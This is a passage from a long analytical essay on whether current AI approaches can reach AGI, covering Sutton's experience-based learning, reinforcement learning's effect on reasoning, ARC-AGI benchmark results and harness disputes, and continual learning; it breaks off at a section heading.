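The best precedent for Sutton's view comes from the game of Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its developers had first trained it to predict human moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it through games against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and used no human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days, a larger version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and some hand-designed features. DeepMind also trained a network purely to imitate human experts, which predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. DeepMind then extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

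David Silver, who led this work and has since founded a company to pursue the idea, drew a general lesson from it with Sutton in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that AI is moving from an era of human data to one in which agents learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Such an agent would learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations, and its reward would come from measurable results instead of a human judge's opinion. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Silver and Sutton also warn that a system that learns to reason from people inherits their mistakes. If it had learned from the thinkers of 300 years ago, it would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and it would have had to interact with the world to learn where Newton was wrong.

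A reward that arrives after months gives little guidance about what to do today. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, which he helped invent. The system learns a value function V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. In its simplest form, the method calculates after every action

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is any reward just received and s′ is the new state. Suppose a chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss puts its chances at 50%, then takes its opponent's queen and puts them at 80%. It has received no reward yet, but δ is 0.3, so the program becomes more likely to make such captures. Sutton thinks the founder of a startup learns in much the same way from signs of progress, years before any payoff.

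Go is an unusually favorable case for learning from experience. DeepMind's programs had the exact rules, so they could play millions of games inside a computer and work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce. Every game between two copies of a program has a clear winner, even if both play at random, so the program can learn from the start, and its opponent improves as it does. An agent that gives fitness advice has none of these advantages. It can only observe its user in real time, and if her sleep improves, it can't easily tell whether its advice was the reason.

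Sutton acknowledges some of this in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab. He says that planning works where people know the rules, as in Go or the proof-checking language Lean, but that no system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. That goes too far, because MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of each game and planned with it, and LeCun's JEPAs do something similar for robots. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

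### Pretraining as a starting point

Developers reply that a language model couldn't start from random play, as AlphaZero did. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible answers of only 100 tokens. A network that chose tokens at random would practically never write a working program, so it would receive no reward and learn nothing. Pretraining makes success common enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

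In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defended pretraining on internet text as "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution built in most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use internet text to bring a network to a useful starting point.

Evolution and pretraining pass on different things. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, less than a thousandth of what a model with a trillion parameters takes up, so it must mostly supply instincts and a good way of learning rather than facts. Pretraining supplies many facts, while developers choose the learning algorithm. Evolution also selected for survival, which is the kind of ground truth Sutton wants. But the comparison still counters his claim that a system without a goal can't provide prior knowledge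 for one that has a goal. A model that has only read a lot of code succeeds at coding tasks far more often than a random network, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start.

Sutton now seems to accept much of this. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends". Javed said the companies could do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is over models not learning after release. That objection applies to any model whose parameters are frozen, however it was trained.

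They still think human effort limits the companies' approach. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, a company would need experts who understood echolocation well enough to simulate it, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. When his interviewer objected that self-driving companies train successfully in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. Much of the reinforcement learning for language models has the same limitation, since someone has to build the tasks and the tests. Beren Millidge, technical head of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if progress stalls, it may be because AI masters everything people turn into a training environment and little else. He thought this unlikely,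 because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If pretraining is only a starting point, reinforcement learning should teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that reinforcement learning often didn't.

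An ordinary test score can't settle the matter, because a model that fails on its first attempt might succeed on its fiftieth. Yue and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce the effect of luck, they made n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

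1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
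| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning did much better than the original model when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original did better when each had 256. Tests on code and on problems with pictures showed the same pattern. Given enough attempts, the original solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

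Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. If one correct attempt is enough to solve a problem, the model averages 6% with one attempt at each and almost 100% with 256. Reinforcement learning then raises the 10% to 90% but lowers the 2% to zero. The model now averages 45% with one attempt but can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is already correct, and does harm when the model can produce the correct answer but usually gives another.

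Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practiced, made models more reliable at what they could already do but did not take them beyond the original model's limits. To check that the original model's correct answers were not just lucky guesses, they examined its reasoning on 25 very hard school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's written solutions improved results no matter how many attempts the model was allowed.

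This seems to support Sutton, since a model that can't exceed what pretraining gave it is limited by human data. But the chance of completing a long task shrinks with every step, so greater reliability at each step can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this shrinking chance a multiplicative barrier and argues that new abilities emerge when training overcomes it.

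The totals can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model began to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems. Luck could explain part of this, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But training only on the hardest problems raised the model's score at 256 attempts above the original model's on difficult tests, which luck doesn't explain well.

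### Experiments that went beyond the base model

Standard reinforcement learning has a particular weakness on hard problems, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0. The training program then gives each attempt the weight

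A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its ability.

Cai and colleagues got around this by using worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they showed the model solutions to about 20 problems near or just past its limit, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score at 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. That is a large gain from a few examples, but the method wouldn't help with a problem that no available teacher can solve.

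In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher. They adapted a puzzle game about factories that sort robots by the colors on their tapes, and wrote it in a programming language they had invented, so a model couldn't have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and rewarding programs for every test case they passed didn't work by itself either. But when the researchers started with this partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, then quickly improved to nearly 100%.

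This is hard to describe as bringing out solutions the model could already produce. The model had failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its success rate was probably below one in 4,000. But the new skill was narrow. In related tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

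Longer training helps as well. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it solved some logic puzzles the original never solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a more modest effect. Short training mostly improved the format of answers. It also corrected the model's answers to 29 school mathematics problems, but the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Sustained training added a small but real gain in reasoning.

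Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained tiny models on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of problems in that range that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, did increase the share solved, even among problems with 15 to 20. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and code, where new abilities were least likely to appear because pretraining covers those subjects heavily.

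Pretraining still mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues moved the problems to a different setting, such as from a zoo to a school, reinforcement learning worked if about 1% of the pretraining data had used the new setting, and failed if only 0.1% had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found something similar using questions about fictional people, which required a model to combine facts it had memorized with facts in the prompt. If the model had learned to use each kind of fact separately, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and it stayed well ahead of the model before reinforcement learning even at 512 attempts. If it had instead practiced the combined questions by imitation, the advantage disappeared by about 32 attempts.

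*Select and Improve* (2026) shows a limit of this process in models that had learned to reason either only forward from the facts or only backward from the goal. Reinforcement learning taught them to apply their strategy to longer problems, but none learned the other one.

Most of these models are very small by the companies' standards. *LUMOS* (2026) found that with 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning's only remaining advantage was finding answers in fewer attempts, though its tests used school-level mathematics that a model of that size has largely mastered. Overall, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning extends and combines skills from earlier training much more readily than it invents new ones. This still leaves a lot of room for new combinations, because 1,000 elementary steps can form 10^30 different sequences of ten, and people have tried very few of them.

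The proofs of open problems that AI produced in 2026 show how much lies in that space. Nobody had written those proofs before, so training on human data evidently doesn't restrict models to results that people already have. We can't tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed, because finding out would require giving the same models many attempts before that training. But asking whether the pretrained model could already produce a long proof is almost meaningless, because even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If a pretrained model would need more attempts than all the world's computers could make, it can't find the proof in any useful sense.

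Sutton can reply that he had already treated mathematics as a separate case before these proofs appeared. A proof checker gives quick feedback based on fixed rules, while a system testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. His forecast that learning from experience will overtake learning from people may still come true in fields like medicine. But the model that learns from experience could be one first trained on human writing, as is already the case in mathematics.

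## Whether the models can handle problems unlike their training

However an AGI gets its skills, it would keep meeting problems that nobody had prepared it for. Generalization, the ability to cope with such problems, comes in degrees. A program trained on millions of chess games generalizes a little if it plays well from positions it has never encountered. It generalizes more if it can read the rules for a ten-by-ten board with an extra piece and play well straight away. It would generalize a great deal if it could work out by experiment what the pieces do and how to win in an unknown game that nobody had explained to it.

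Critics mostly accept that language models can handle the easier problems unlike those in their training, but they doubt that more training of the same sort will let models handle the hardest ones. This is difficult to check because training sets are so vast that a model that solves a new kind of problem can look just like one that was trained on something similar.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

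In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data or enough hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of S × GD / (P + E)

S is the level of skill the system reaches at a task. GD is generalization difficulty, which is how far the task goes beyond the practice examples. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before it started, and E for experience, the relevant information it picked up while learning. Chollet measures GD, P and E relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

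Suppose three systems learn the same card game equally well, with S at 1 and GD at 0.6. System A knew a little about such games (P = 0.2) and needed few rounds of practice (E = 0.1), so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. System B knew as little but needed many more rounds (E = 0.4), so it scores 1. System C needed as few rounds as A, but only because its developers had trained it on hundreds of similar games (P = 0.5). It also scores 1, although counting rounds alone would rank it equal to A.

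Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since no method can find the shortest program for every task. The difference between A and C matters when a task resembles nothing in the earlier training, because C then loses its advantage. For other tasks, a company might not care about the difference, since customers want a system that learns their business quickly, whatever it knew beforehand.

Sutskever drew a similar contrast between two students in his November 2025 interview with Patel. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorizing every technique. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first, only more so. This would explain why models that excel at contests could still do ordinary work badly. In his example, a model fixes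 a bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by bringing back the original. He suspects researchers contributed to the problem by designing reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind.

That fairly describes how developers train models, but it doesn't show that the method will fail. A model can drill for 10,000 hours in each of a thousand subjects, which no student has time to do, and after that much practice fewer subjects may be new to it.

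### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which seemed to show that reasoning models break down as problems get harder. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

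On the easiest puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than models that answered directly. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond some level of difficulty, both kinds of model failed completely. The reasoning models wrote less as they approached that level, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

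Alex Lawsen raised two main objections in a reply he wrote with an AI model, though he later described parts of the reply as a joke. First, the Apple team made the models write out every move, so very long solutions couldn't fit within the output limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one correctly. Second, the team marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs of travelers across under the rules.

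The objection that some puzzles were impossible holds for those puzzles, but the models also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The output limit explains less than it seems to. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens if each move takes ten, and the models could write 64,000. A simpler explanation is that small errors compound, as LeCun warned. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model has a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves right.

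Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this explanation on a much longer puzzle in November 2025. They solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They had a language model choose one move at a time, sampled several answers for each move, and picked one by vote. Since they told the model which strategy to follow, the result shows that language models can carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that they can discover one.

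The river crossing remains the more interesting failure in the Apple study. One model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of a river crossing that takes 11. The Apple team suspected that the model had seen fewer large river-crossing puzzles in training. Another possibility is that the crossing requires more search than the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved by following a fixed procedure. To separate these explanations, researchers need puzzles that are new to the model but not especially long.

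### The ARC puzzles

Chollet had designed puzzles of this kind to go with his definition. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small colored grids, each with an input and an output. For example, every input might contain several gray shapes, while in every output the shape with a hole in it is red. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the exact output for a new input. Every puzzle has a different rule. Chollet tried to limit the prior knowledge needed to what young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so that language and general knowledge wouldn't help much.

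Making models larger brought little progress on its own. Chollet estimates that developers scaled up their base models by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and early 2025, while their best score rose from 0 to around 10%. Reasoning models did far better. OpenAI's o3-preview scored above 75% in December 2024, according to The Decoder.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It also runs an annual contest in which competitors must use limited hardware with no internet connection. The 2025 winner scored 24% and the runner-up 16.5%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed the 85% target, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

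The contest scores are good evidence against memorized answers. The final puzzles are secret, and a system without an internet connection can't look anything up or send the puzzles back to its makers. Frieder (2026), one of the top competitors, describes his system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Copies of an open language model write programs to transform the input grid into the output, then test them on the example pairs. Another agent inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and 12 hours of computing.

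Comparing models with people requires care because ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every puzzle doesn't mean that a typical person can. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize required that at least two people solve each puzzle within two attempts, and about nine or ten people tried each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study of the original ARC puzzles, in which 1,729 people hired online averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on a harder public set.

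### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that at each step a model gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells the model which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by acting, as in the most demanding version of the chess example.

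The score depends on how many actions the model needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model that finishes every level in no more than that number scores 100%. Above the median, the formula squares the ratio of the median to the model's count, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. A low score can therefore mean either that a model failed or that it succeeded but used many more actions than people typically did.

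This scoring accounts for E in Chollet's formula, because each action is a piece of experience, but not for P, the relevant knowledge the model had before the game. It also doesn't limit how long the model thinks between actions.

For the first few months, models hardly scored at all on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and found three recurring kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results on ARC Prize's unpublished games. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while a provider adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built.

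| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the September result. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI might complete the games but would need much more exploration than people. Instead, it found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked.

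People still learn the games more cheaply. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. This difference matters if AGI has to match human efficiency in every respect, as ARC Prize's definition seems to require, but much less for forecasting what models can learn, because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

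### Whether the harness deserves the credit

OpenAI disputed its July score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned privately before each action, but the standard harness at the time then deleted that reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at nearly every turn, and it gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

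The company then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

Chollet accepted much of the argument, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

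Constantin (2026) is more skeptical in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. She also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best score with the standard harness.

Constantin is right about the comparison, but the headline is overstated. The adapter preserves what the model has worked out, which something has to do when a model's parameters are frozen. It contains no information about the games. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, on public games that seem to be easier, since its standard score was higher there too. Most of the difference between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model. With the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

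The result with the reasoning setting off is harder to interpret. If that setting switched off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

The harness built by Zeng and colleagues has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the scores somewhat. More importantly, they had already decided how the model should investigate an unfamiliar game, and working that out is much of what Chollet wanted to test. Their result shows that Sol could infer the rules when people supplied the method, months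 before Astra did so without being given one.

This kind of help may be getting less useful. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, a winner of an early round of the 2026 contest, found that hand-built tools made its system worse. The team credited its progress to better base models and to letting the model see images. Faisal writes that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%.

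The remaining gap between the two harnesses does reveal a weakness. The standard harness now lets a model write notes and carry forward whatever it chooses, but Astra often recorded too little, perhaps because its training had accustomed it to a different kind of memory. A person who had to play from notes would soon learn what to write down. An unfamiliar way of taking notes is also a new situation, and Astra adapted to it less well than to the games.

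### Whether the companies trained for the test

Keeping the games secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training it on similar ones. OpenAI's o3-preview had trained on many of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colors correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't explain which color each one stood for. That suggests ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. According to The Decoder, laboratories now tune their systems to the benchmark.

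If a company trains a model on thousands of invented games and the model then quickly learns a new, hidden game of the same sort, the model resembles system C in the card-game example. Chollet anticipated this problem in his 2019 paper and argued that a proper test should be new to the developers as well as to the system. ARC-AGI-3 met that standard better in March than in September, by which time developers had spent months with the public games.

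A moderate score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is weak evidence of general ability, because small, specialized systems can achieve one. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 contest winner's score, and nobody would call such a model generally intelligent. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public puzzles. The program searches for short rules that explain the example grids, and it costs less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Neither system comes close to 91%, however.

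If Astra had become much better at handling new problems in general, its other scores should have risen too, and the evidence that they did is mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report on the launch, notes that Astra came first on Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks, with 169 points. But on Artificial Analysis' index, which tests knowledge, code and reading, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its eightfold improvement on unfamiliar games did not visibly raise that score. Perhaps those tests depend more on knowledge than on quick learning, or perhaps some of the improvement on the games came from practice.

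Other evidence suggests that the ability extends beyond the benchmark. OpenAI cites a demonstration by the business professor Ethan Mollick, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The training data may have included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, though, so the sequel may not have been entirely new to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with a simulated humanoid, though uneven, is better evidence, because controlling a body is less like what language models usually do. On this evidence, recent models can learn many new tasks quickly, but their ability still varies a lot across kinds of task.

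Chollet has changed his mind about the pace of progress. In 2024 he told Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*), because he thought excitement about language models had drawn people away from other ideas. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas, though it ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models in importance. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said after Astra's result that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he now expected AGI sooner.

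Chollet's earlier criticism of the scale-alone view holds up well. Larger base models had barely improved their scores on his puzzles, and the big gains came with reasoning. But the results also support the scale-plus-improvement view, because developers added reasoning within the existing approach, and the resulting models did better than Chollet had expected on the test he designed to expose that approach's limits.

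ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

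### Symbols that nobody programmed

Marcus has a theory of why neural networks generalize badly. In an experiment published in 1998, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, giving it only even ones, such as 0110. The network learned to copy even numbers that it hadn't seen, but when given an odd number such as 0111, it output 0110. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the part of the network that produced the last digit had only learned to output 0.

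A person who sees a few of these examples infers that the output equals the input and applies that rule to any number. Marcus argued that this requires symbols, in particular variables that can stand for anything, and that networks of this type don't acquire them from examples. He has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic machinery.

Astra's notes on the games look a lot like what he had in mind. The model invented a shorthand to keep track of its plans. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two colored mechanisms. It recorded which coordinates operated which control, and in another game it noted its position, its direction and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or dense.

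In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. But he thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the result and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

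Developers can reply that the shorthand came out of training and nobody at OpenAI had to build it into the model. Marcus has claimed that good generalization needs symbols and rules that apply to any value. Astra's notes support this, at least for games. He has also claimed that developers would have to add the machinery for handling symbols, because training a network wouldn't produce it. The notes count against that claim, because in ARC Prize's two main harnesses Astra had no special software for working with symbols and simply wrote them as text and read them back.

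Marcus has a better case when a model can also run code. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A neural network that writes programs for an ordinary computer to run is a neurosymbolic system by any reasonable definition. But the companies already sell models that work this way, so it isn't a new paradigm for them.

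Combining the two approaches in other ways has also helped, though less. When Case and Danger joined their symbolic program to the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, higher than either had scored alone. They value symbols mainly because people can read and check them and because the programs cost little to run, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

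A language model can misapply a rule that it wrote down correctly, because it still has to predict what comes next when it rereads its own shorthand. A computer running a program applies the rule the same way every time. Marcus's worry about robustness therefore applies most strongly when the model can't turn its rules into code. Shorthand suits games unusually well because a few lines can describe a game completely. A description of a hospital ward would need a very long list of exceptions, some of which would be out of date within a week.

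## Whether a model can be general without learning on the job

People cope with a workplace full of exceptions by learning them as they go. Suppose a new editor at a video podcast cuts interviews competently in her first week but picks dull clips to promote them. After six months she knows what the host likes and what the audience watches, and she works faster. A language model might do better than her in the first week. But its developers have frozen its parameters (weights), so it starts each episode with the same abilities, plus whatever instructions and notes it receives.

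In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his show. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He kept paying people to do this work because they got better at it, and he had no way to make a model do the same.

### What counts as continual learning

What the editor does is continual learning, since what she picks up on the job lasts and doesn't displace what she knew before. Developers have several substitutes for it:

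- A long context keeps the full record of earlier episodes, including the host's corrections, in the text the model is processing. The record has to fit.
- Saved notes are shorter, but they contain only what the model thought worth writing down.
- Retrieval searches a store of past material and adds the relevant pieces to the context. It works when something in the current task points to the right piece.
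- Periodic retraining produces a new version of the model from newer data. The version in use learns nothing in the meantime.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests only require a model to answer questions about past conversations it has been given, which shows that it can look things up but not that it has learned from them. Feedback that improves later behavior is stronger evidence of learning. For example, a model has learned if fifty corrections lead it to make better cuts in an episode unlike any it was corrected on, whereas recalling that the host hates puns takes only memory. A model that keeps what it learned in notes could in principle meet this standard, because the standard doesn't depend on where the learning is stored.

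### The case against frozen weights

The argument that frozen weights rule out AGI starts from the premise that an AGI has to do most jobs as well as people do. In most jobs, people rely on skill they build up over months of doing the work. Lasting skill has to be stored in the weights, and developers freeze the weights at release, so no model with frozen weights can be an AGI.

The disputed claim is the one about where skill is stored. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. If this is a definition, it makes the claim true but doesn't settle whether a model with frozen weights could do the editor's job. A computer processor never changes, yet with enough writable memory it can run any program, including one that learns. So frozen weights don't rule out learning in principle, and the dispute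 is about what works in practice.

O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, give a practical reason for storing what a model learns in its weights. They call current models amnesiacs, because a model whose context fills up has to start again from a summary. A standard transformer also stores numbers for every token in its context, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters uses about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a context of about 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the model itself. An editor who heard speech throughout every working day would take in about 12 million tokens in six months, while the largest contexts of the leading models hold about one million.

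Patel doubts that a good summary could replace those 12 million tokens, even though most of them aren't worth keeping. He compares relying on summaries to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which would never be good enough. He also saw a coding agent undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

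Some skills, such as playing the saxophone, can't be written down, and the brain handles them separately from memories of events. In 1962, Brenda Milner reported that Henry Molaison, who could no longer form new memories of events, got better over three days at tracing a star seen in a mirror, although he never remembered having practiced. A model with good notes, by contrast, has a record of the practice but may lack the skill. But playing an instrument is an extreme case. Much of what an editor learns can be put into words, and a model can also keep examples of good cuts and imitate them.

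### Why training on new material erases the old

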